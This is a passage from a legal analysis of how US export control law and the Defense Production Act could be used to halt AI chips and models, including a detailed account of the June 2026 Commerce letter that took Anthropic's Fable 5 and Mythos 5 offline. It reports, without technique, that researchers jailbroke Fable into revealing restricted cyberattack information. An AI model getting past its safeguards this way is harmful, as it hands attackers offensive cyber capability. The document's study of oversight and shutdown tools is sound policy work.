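To order Nvidia to disable chips abroad, the government might cite a catch-all clause in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4813*, which allows any other lawful action "necessary to carry out this subchapter". However, the clause supports controls found elsewhere in ECRA, which cover exports, transfers and listed activities. After the Supreme Court's close reading of IEEPA in the tariff case, it would be a weak basis for a new power over installed machines. ECRA also carries over IEEPA's protection for information, including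 most of the Berman Amendment.

### What installed chips need from suppliers

BIS can cut a data center off from its suppliers, but the chips can run day to day without most of what those suppliers provide.

| What suppliers withhold | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|
| New hardware | None, though the site cannot expand |
| Firmware and drivers | They run on the old versions, with any security flaws left in place |
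| Repair and spare parts | They fail gradually, over months and years |
| Paid software licenses | Some software may stop at renewal, but the chips still work |
| Rented computing time | The customer can lose access within minutes, but others can use the chips |

Even a complete ban on repairs would disable chips slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day, or 9,000 a year. Restarting the machine clears some faults, so more than nine in ten of the chips would probably still work after a year without repairs.

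### Is-informed letters

BIS can send an is-informed letter without first writing a public rule. In August 2022, BIS told Nvidia it needed a license to ship A100s and H100s to China. In April 2025 it did the same for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Neither letter stopped the chips already in Chinese data centers. In June 2026, officials applied export controls to AI models themselves in a letter to Anthropic.

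A letter can also apply to goods already in transit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) clarified that, under certain controls aimed at weapons proliferation, a company notified during a shipment must obtain a license before completing it.

Firmware and drivers can be exports too, so a letter could forbid Nvidia from sending them to Site C. The letter may not cover some drivers, because the EAR exclude published software and Nvidia offers many drivers for public download. A complete ban on firmware would also block an update that disables the chips, unless BIS licensed it. BIS could do so within hours, but the letter would not require Nvidia to write or send the update.

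BIS can also use letters to restrict deemed exports. It could require a license before an American company shows controlled firmware source code to foreign engineers. That might delay their work on the next version, but the installed version would keep running.

### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order cuts a named company or person off from American goods. *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure. BIS asks the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement to sign the order, which he can do without hearing from the target. BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation" of export law, but it does not have to know when the violation will happen if the circumstances make one likely.

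A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days, and the Assistant Secretary can renew it. An appeal does not suspend it. An administrative law judge has ten working days to recommend a decision on the appeal, and the Under Secretary then has five working days to decide. ECRA's exemption from ordinary APA review makes it less likely that a court would quickly block the order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2024) named three companies and two people in the United Arab Emirates. A similar order against Site C's owner could take effect within a day, but BIS would need evidence of a likely export violation, not just evidence that the owner's AI system was dangerous.

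The standard terms of a denial order appear at the end of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 764*. Nobody may export American items to the denied company, help it acquire them or service the exported items it holds. Servicing means installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing, so Nvidia could not help with a firmware update. The terms make no exception for an update meant to stop the chips, so BIS would have to authorize it separately.

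The terms may also forbid the company to run its chips. They bar it from taking part in any transaction involving exported items, and they list "using" as an example of forbidden conduct. BIS could read that as a ban on using the chips. The owner could reply that the terms cover only transactions, and that running a chip bought two years ago is not one.

The target of an order may ignore it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first denied export privileges to Azur Air, a Russian airline, in April 2022. In 2025 it renewed the order again, finding "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations". Export controls are easier to apply to aircraft than to chips, because a single flight into Russia by an American-made aircraft can be an illegal reexport, while a chip can run for years without crossing a border.

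### General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten is the closest thing in the EAR to a ban on using installed chips. It bars anyone who knows that a violation has occurred in connection with an exported item from using, storing, selling, financing or servicing that item. It applies most obviously to smugglers' customers. An operator who learns that its H100s reached Malaysia illegally must stop running them, and a repair company that learns the same may not service them.

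BIS has applied this prohibition to installed equipment before. When the United States lifted its embargo on Libya in April 2004, Libya had American equipment that exporters had shipped there illegally. Anyone who knew this would have broken the law by using or repairing the equipment without permission. BIS therefore wrote an exception for less sensitive "installed base" items, on condition that people reported how the equipment had arrived. More sensitive items still required a license, which BIS was inclined to grant for civilian uses and refuse for military or police ones.

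In May 2025 BIS applied the same reasoning to AI chips. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors risked violating General Prohibition Ten, because Huawei had probably designed or produced them with American technology and without the necessary license. The warning gave companies with American customers or suppliers a reason to avoid Ascend chips, but it did not switch any of them off.

The prohibition does not cover chips that arrived lawfully, but a later unlicensed transfer to a new user or a breach of a license condition could bring them within it. It would then bind anyone who knew of the violation, and BIS could make sure people knew by writing to them. American contractors would probably leave within days, but the chips would keep running until the operator complied.

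### Support by US persons

The EAR also restrict services by US persons, meaning American citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires them to have a license to "support" certain weapons programs or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist one of these uses, so it can cover repairs, technical help and cloud computing.

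BIS can also notify someone that an activity needs a license. A senior official can give the notice orally if a signed version follows within two working days. This could be the fastest tool in export law for rented chips, because an American cloud company could get a phone call and suspend the customer the same hour. If a foreign owner runs its own chips, American engineers would have to stop helping, but the owner's staff could keep the machines on.

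The section also has special rules for semiconductors, which cover equipment and services for making chips in China and other restricted countries but not the operation of finished AI chips.

Most AI emergencies would fall outside the list of forbidden uses. Danger alone would not bring a system under the list, even if it attacked hospitals on its own. A system designing a biological weapon might be covered, because the ban on supporting such weapons applies "in or by any country or destination worldwide". ECRA also requires US persons, "wherever located", to get licenses for activities that "may support" the design of biological weapons.

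BIS could argue that these words cover even an American operator in Virginia that knows its chips are being used to design a pathogen for use as a weapon. The operator might answer that an export law concerns only foreign weapons programs, or that it did not know what a general-purpose model was being used for. BIS's argument is untested, but it is the best basis in export law for stopping chips at Site A.

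### Writing a shutdown duty into a license

An export license can contain a duty to act. ECRA lets the Commerce Department attach conditions that bind both American and foreign persons, and Part 764 makes it a violation to fail to take an action that a license requires. Because the exporter and buyer accept the conditions in return for the shipment, BIS would not need a new power to compel them during an emergency, though it would still have to connect the duty to ECRA's purposes.

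A workable condition would assign a task to each party:

1. Before shipment, the exporter installs offline licensing of the kind Petrie proposed and proves that it works.
2. The buyer agrees in writing to leave it on, report where the chips are and shut them down by hand within hours of a notice from BIS.
3. The vendor agrees to withhold the next technical license when it receives the same notice.

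The manual shutdown is the only part that could apply to current chips without new firmware. If the buyer refuses to carry it out, BIS would also have a clear violation to cite, and General Prohibition Ten would then forbid the buyer to keep using the chips, even though they arrived lawfully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 750* requires the exporter to comply with all license conditions except those directed at another party, and to send each party, in writing, the conditions that bind it. This could cause trouble if the exporter is a company that assembles servers and has no access to Nvidia's signing key. BIS would then have to impose the technical duty on Nvidia directly, or require the exporter to obtain Nvidia's agreement before shipping.

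A license usually lasts four years. Its conditions can continue to bind the buyer after delivery, but they end if BIS later allows the same item to be exported without a license. BIS could accidentally cancel the shutdown duty by relaxing its controls on an aging chip. Chips sent to countries where no license is needed would never carry the duty. However, BIS could attach similar terms to a license exception, a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions.

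BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. This power is effective while the chips are still on a ship, because BIS can order them returned or unloaded. BIS probably could not use a revision to add a shutdown duty to chips already delivered, because the buyer accepted the earlier terms and the licensed export is over.

### Current licenses and rules

No published American rule for advanced chips is known to require a remote-disable mechanism. The Bureau of Industry and Security's older standard license conditions were much simpler. Examples in its *Standard License Condition FAQs* barred buyers from reexporting an item without permission, changing its stated use or putting it to military use. The bureau stopped using these conditions routinely after December 8, 2014, because the Export Administration Regulations already contained the same restrictions.

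The January 2026 rule on chips for China also applies mostly before shipment. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that BIS used to presume it would deny licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but now considers applications case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to confirm that they do not exceed the permitted specifications. The report mentions no duty to disable the chips later.

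The laboratory test would be a convenient time to check an off-switch, since the chips are in the United States. Chinese customers might not buy chips with an off-switch, however, given their government's earlier suspicions about backdoors.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The public announcement did not mention a remote shutdown. The department does not normally publish individual licenses, so one of them could contain a confidential shutdown clause. Bills in Congress would require chips to verify their location, which is a separate function from remote shutdown.

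### When the foreign owner disconnects the chips

If Site C's license required a shutdown within six hours and the Malaysian owner unplugged the internet connection instead, Nvidia's monitoring service would stop receiving data from the chips, and no halt command could reach them. A rental business would lose its income, but a training run could continue.

With offline licensing, disconnecting a chip would work against its owner, because the chip could not collect its next license. The owner could keep the chips running only by breaking the protection or by having saved enough licenses beforehand. Without such a mechanism, BIS could only punish the owner for refusing. It could add the owner to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special export licenses, and publicly warn that General Prohibition Ten now applied to the chips.

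The maximum civil fine under ECRA is $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, so the maximum fine could reach $6 billion. Willful violators also face the same criminal penalties as under IEEPA. These penalties would matter to an owner with an American bank or parent company, but an owner with neither might keep running the chips. American agents could not enter the building without Malaysia's consent.

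### Export control at the three sites

| | Transaction ban | Use ban | Compelled act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | Little effect on installed chips | Very weak, except perhaps for biological or chemical weapons | None |
| Site B, foreign owner | Mostly limited to technology and future exports | Weak without a violation or a listed end use | None |
| Site B, foreign renter | Strong for a listed end use, otherwise weak | Can remove the renter but not stop the owner | None |
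| Site C before shipment | Strong | Strong if written into the license | Strong if written into the license |
| Site C after shipment | Strong against American suppliers | Arguable after a violation, hard to enforce | Only if the license already requires it |

At Site A, the government might also try to use the Commerce Department's power under ECRA to "inspect, search, detain, or seize" items subject to its controls. Advanced chips are on the control list even while they are in Virginia. But the power is for enforcing export controls, and an American owner who was not exporting anything would argue that there was nothing to enforce. Officials would also normally need a warrant to enter and take the machines.

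Foreign ownership of the chips at Site B matters less under export control law than under IEEPA. Handing a finished chip to a foreign company inside the United States is not a deemed export, because that term covers only technology and source code. A denial order would not help much, since it bans servicing only for items that have been or will be exported. But if the foreign company rents out its chips for Chinese military intelligence, the American operator must stop serving it at once.

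At Site C, BIS has the most control before the chips are delivered, when it can refuse the license, stop the shipment or insist on a shutdown clause. After delivery, its control depends mainly on the owner's need for more American chips. An owner planning to buy the next generation would have a strong reason to obey a halt order, but one that already expected the United States to refuse the sale would have little to lose by disobeying.

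## The June 2026 export order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to restrict two AI models that were already in service. Their developer, Anthropic, took both offline for every user the same night. Export officials had used such letters against chip shipments for years, but legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) say the officials had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model.

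### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable to the public with heavy safeguards. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

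Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got Fable to reveal restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday, June 11, according to media reports that Nolan (2026) summarized for Fortune.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the company's side of what happened next, from an unnamed source. The government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., and both models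 were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

Anthropic refused an oral demand in the afternoon but obeyed a written order that evening. It complied because the second demand came as a formal legal order, although many lawyers later doubted the order's legal basis.

### What the letter required

Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual license to export, reexport or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report. Under the regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization incorporated abroad. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Lutnick threatened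 "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

He cited two provisions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out what each one allows:

- Under 15 CFR 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for specific transactions in any item subject to the EAR. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
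- Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, Commerce can set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The ECRA provision could make the models controlled technology, and the regulation could then let Commerce impose the license requirement by letter.

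### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not bar Americans from using Fable. It left its other models running. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. On Commerce's reading, a single answer to a Canadian student in Boston could have been an unlicensed export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

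Those who lost access included friendly governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the June letter made Anthropic cut off these American allies, a presidential memorandum had told American security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their own forces depend on.

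Americans lost access too because identity checks were too weak to separate them from foreign users. A company that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have obeyed the same letter by cutting off only the foreign customers. As AI companies learn more about who their users are, an order of this kind will block less use of their models.

### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

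The letter depended on treating access to a model as an export of it. Access by a person abroad would have to count as sending the model out of the country, and access by a foreigner in the United States would have to count as a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reading stretches the word considerably. A user sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. It also excluded "theoretical or potential access", because a release has to reveal the underlying technology.

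BIS had taken the same approach to cloud services. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control as long as the provider handed over no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on those opinions and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power, though Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

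Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, Commerce could argue that open access amounts to handing the model over.

The rules on ordinary software count against this. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly. Distillation may be far more productive than reverse engineering, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, a risk that comes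 from enormous numbers of queries is a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop a foreigner from asking a single question.

Commerce had a stronger legal case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them work directly with the weights, and anyone who has the weights and the architecture has the whole model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. It might also have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

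### Individual answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a way around the problem of release. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable writes instructions for such an attack, the answer itself may be technology, and Anthropic plainly releases it to whoever asked. A ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution, and Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones.

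He published this on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the full text of the letter. The letter's wording fits his theory poorly. Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the two models by name. He did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled item that those answers would help someone develop or use. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user has at most potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

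The theory could still support a narrower order. For example, Commerce could require a license for working exploit code and let the developer decide whether to filter out that code or withdraw the model.

Anthropic had another possible defense, because the EAR do not cover software that its owner has already distributed widely. This defense is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if Fable's users never received the model, Anthropic can hardly claim to have distributed it to them.

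### How strong the authority was

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face. The EAR have long covered intangible technology as well as goods, ECRA expressly provides for interim controls on new technologies, and BIS regularly imposes license requirements by letter. Congress also appears to have accepted BIS's practice of treating some releases inside the country as exports. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities gave some factual support to the fear of foreign military use.

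The breadth of the order is harder to defend. It used a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries to ban foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians and Japanese. BIS letters about chips usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the scope of this one unprecedented. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can use a customer in any country as a front. That would justify a broad ban, but Lutnick did not make this argument or explain what military intelligence use he had in mind.

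On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before the department identifies a technology as emerging (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the is-informed letter had not needed one. According to S&P Global (2026), he was contrasting such letters with license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. This distinction explains why BIS could act by letter, but it does not settle whether section 4817 has a process of its own.

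IEEPA would not have been an easy substitute, although the government has used it to control remote computing, through Treasury sanctions on Russia that restrict some cloud services. The standing emergency over foreign technology concerns what Americans import, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review essay also argues that the Berman Amendment limits IEEPA but not the EAR. However, ECRA carries over most of that amendment, so the same objection may apply to the June letter.

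The legal authority was strongest for employees who handle model weights and weakest for ordinary customers. Lutnick's letter treated both groups alike, and it had such a large effect because it covered customers.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The letter cited the danger of foreign military use but gave no facts. Officials gave other reasons through the press. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Politico, in remarks relayed by the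 privacy association IAPP, that the controls were a "last resort" after hours of pleading.

Some reports also mentioned fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account rested on a single source, and that Anthropic said nobody in government had raised it with the company.

Other officials complained about the company's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they claimed that Anthropic had failed to honor a June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity. That order set up a voluntary program for showing new models to the government before release, so not complying did not break the law. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

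In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. The company said it consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new model in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

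In a later account on June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company had since given the same task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests, but they had some outside support, as more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

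Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He attributed the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding does not show what they advised on June 12, and the government has not published the evaluation.

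Part of the disagreement was about which standard to apply. Hoefer distinguishes controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do from controls on any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's objection assumes the first standard, under which withdrawing Fable achieves little if a rival's model can do the same work. The argument for the second is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that compares a model with its competitors before stopping it may act too late. But nearly every advanced model has some sensitive ability, and Commerce had published no test for choosing which ones to restrict.

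### How the controls ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and the talks continued for two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He cited "significant progress" and found that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos to organizations named in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

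Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable stayed under restriction. The Commerce Department could name every organization that would use Mythos, which it could not do for a public product like Fable.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access from July 1. The models were offline for 18 days, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", to ensure agreement across the government and strengthen American leadership in AI. He gave no details of what had changed, Gold (2026) noted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* for CNN.

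Anthropic said in a post that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding work than before. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The letter therefore served as leverage as well as a stop order, because it kept the models off the market until Anthropic had changed the product and agreed to cooperate more closely.

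Kessler told the committee that other companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

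### From models to chips

Anthropic could obey so quickly because it controlled the service. Its staff withdrew the two models without needing a chip vendor, a utility or new firmware. No chip had to stop, and the company's other models stayed online. Under the reported terms, its American employees could have gone on running Fable internally or training its successor. That would be a serious gap if the danger came from the system rather than its users, because restricting who may send prompts to a misaligned model does not stop it from running.

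Commerce's theory that answering a prompt releases a model's technology also does not extend easily to the chips that run the model. Even if the theory is correct, renting out an H100 in Virginia does not release Nvidia's chip design.

At Site A, a similar letter could require the operator to cut off a public chatbot's foreign users, and perhaps all users if it could not tell which were foreign. A training run staffed entirely by Americans would continue. At Site B, a letter could require an American developer to withdraw its model from a foreign company that rents the chips, but that company could load another model. At Site C, the developer could cut off access if the weights had stayed on its servers, but a copy already stored in Malaysia would keep working for whoever held it. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's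 servers were a chokepoint in June, but there is none once a model has been downloaded.

The speed also depended on Anthropic's willingness to comply. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, and it was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. It publicly disputed the order but obeyed it. If it had refused, Fable would have stayed online while Commerce sought penalties.

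No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. The blogger thezvi argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic was in no position to challenge it but would plausibly have won if it had. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

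## The Defense Production Act

Unlike IEEPA and export control, the Defense Production Act (DPA) does not require a foreign element. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could give military needs priority in American factories. It can apply to an American company that runs American chips for American customers, so it is more promising at Site A than either of the other laws. However, Congress wrote it to get things made, and a halt order would stop production.

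The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes the Act's three working parts. Title I, on which a halt order would rest, lets the President give orders to companies. Title III lets him pay them to expand production. Title VII contains definitions, general powers and the date on which most of the Act expires.

### Priority orders and allocation

Before issuing an order under 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), the President must decide that it is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", but he does not have to declare an emergency. The Act defines national defense to include military programs, energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Stopping an AI system that was attacking a power grid would easily fit this definition, but stopping one that had only behaved alarmingly in tests would need more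 explanation.

Presidents have delegated most of these decisions. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 divides the economy among six departments and gives Commerce everything not assigned to another, including chips and data centers. BIS runs the Commerce system. But Commerce can use the power only to support programs that a department has found, in writing, to promote the national defense. The Defense Department makes that finding for military programs, the Energy Department for energy, and the Department of Homeland Security for most others. So in a civilian AI emergency, officials in two departments would probably have to sign, though both could sign on the same day.

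Title I lets the President require a company to accept certain contracts, if it is able to carry them out, and to perform them before all others. Officials do this with a rated order, a contract that carries a priority rating. A DO rating puts the contract ahead of ordinary business, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO contracts too. The company must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The government regularly uses rated orders in defense buying, including for software.

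The President can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in the manner and to the extent he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. This power does not depend on a contract. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production.

To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find under § 4511(b) that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market so badly that it causes appreciable hardship. President Trump made these findings for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020. The Congressional Research Service's report on the modernization bill describes them as conditions for any use of Title I,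 but the statute requires them only for controls on general distribution.

An order to idle one data center probably would not control the general distribution of AI chips. An order to idle every large cluster in the country might, and the required findings would then be awkward to make. AI chips are arguably scarce and critical, but the findings are premised on the government needing more of the material than the market will provide, and in a halt the government would not want the chips at all.

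### What an allocation order can forbid

Commerce's allocation rules are in 15 CFR 700.30 to 700.36. Section 700.33 lists three kinds of order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of something a company may devote to a particular use. A directive requires a person to "take or refrain from taking certain actions".

The section's examples of a directive are unusually close to a halt order. A directive can make a company stop or reduce production of an item, prohibit the use of selected materials, services or facilities, or divert them to another purpose. The same rules define "item" to include technical information and services, so officials could describe a training run as the production of a model and order the company to stop. They could also prohibit the use of the building where the run happens.

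Commerce's regulations considerably narrow its power to allocate. Under section 700.30, its policy is to allocate only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or when relying on them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. No company should have to give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. Under section 700.31, Commerce must first write a plan that describes the supply problem, lists the sources of supply and estimates the effect on civilians. Idling a single dangerous data center would not address a supply problem, and it would place the whole burden on one company.

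Commerce wrote these rules and could amend them, but not instantly. The President could avoid the problem by acting directly under the statute, which has no provisions on supply plans or fair shares.

An allocation order must include a signature, a description of the required action, and calendar dates for its start and end. The recipient must comply as soon as the order takes effect. A company that cannot fully comply must tell Commerce immediately and do as much as it can (15 CFR 700.35). There is no waiting period or need for court approval.

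### Idling a data center

The Act's definitions favor the government, because an operator would have difficulty arguing that a data center falls outside all of them. "Facilities" include all types of buildings and services related to their use. "Materials" include components and products, which covers chips. "Services" include any effort incidental to the "use" of an industrial resource.

A company challenging a halt order would have a better argument about the word "allocate". To allocate something ordinarily means to share it out, and an order that leaves 100,000 chips idle does not do that. Congress's findings at the start of the Act concern the ability of American industry to supply materials and services for national defense. On this reading, officials may stop one kind of production only to get another. The regulation's examples seem to draw on wartime orders that followed this logic.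 In 1942 the government stopped the manufacture of civilian cars so that the factories could build military equipment, and it closed gold mines so that miners would move to more useful metals.

Later practice also supports the narrower reading. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The main exception was during the coronavirus pandemic, when, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of certain masks and surgical gloves in April 2020. That order was a prohibition, but its purpose was to keep supplies in the country. Recent uses of the Act have also mostly aimed to expand production. In October 2026, President Trump directed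 officials to use Title III to increase oil production and refining, according to the National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA*.

The government could reply that Congress has since widened the definition of national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that this sometimes requires stopping whatever is attacking it. The statute also lets the President allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. A condition that nobody may run a particular model intrudes much less than taking over a factory's output.

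Officials could make the order easier to defend by diverting the chips instead of idling them. They could direct the operator of Site A to end the dangerous job and reserve the machines for cyber defense work. This would fit the ordinary meaning of "allocate" and one of the regulation's examples. The defense work would have to be real, because otherwise the owner could show a court that the machines had sat idle for weeks. If the system had compromised the servers, loading new work onto them would be dangerous until engineers had checked them.

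If the operator rents out its chips, the government could also use a rated order. An agency could place a DX-rated order for all the computing time at the site, which would displace every other customer, and then run nothing. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the order would cost $4.8 million a day. The owner would still receive its normal income. But the regulations forbid buyers to use a rating for more than they need, and the order would be slower than a phone call to the operator, because even in an emergency the company has at least six hours to accept or reject it. A company that uses its chips only to train its own models could normally refuse, because the rules let a supplier turn down orders for services that it provides only to itself, although Commerce can override that refusal.

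### The Justice Department's broad reading

In March 2026 the Justice Department interpreted Title I more broadly than most earlier uses of it had required. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) concerns Sable, a company that wanted to restart an offshore oil field in California. State agencies were blocking its pipeline, so Sable asked the Energy Department to order it to operate the field, so that the order would override state law. The office concluded that such an order would be lawful, and executive agencies normally follow its legal opinions.

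In the opinion, the office rejects the objection that "allocate" covers only the distribution of things that already exist. It reasons that the President can also allocate services, which the Act defines to include any effort needed for production, so he can allocate "productive capacity itself" and make a company produce. The office also points to his discretion over the manner and extent of allocation, and quotes the regulation on directives that make people refrain from acting. It cites a federal district court in Texas that read the allocation power as letting the President require meat plants to stay open during the pandemic.

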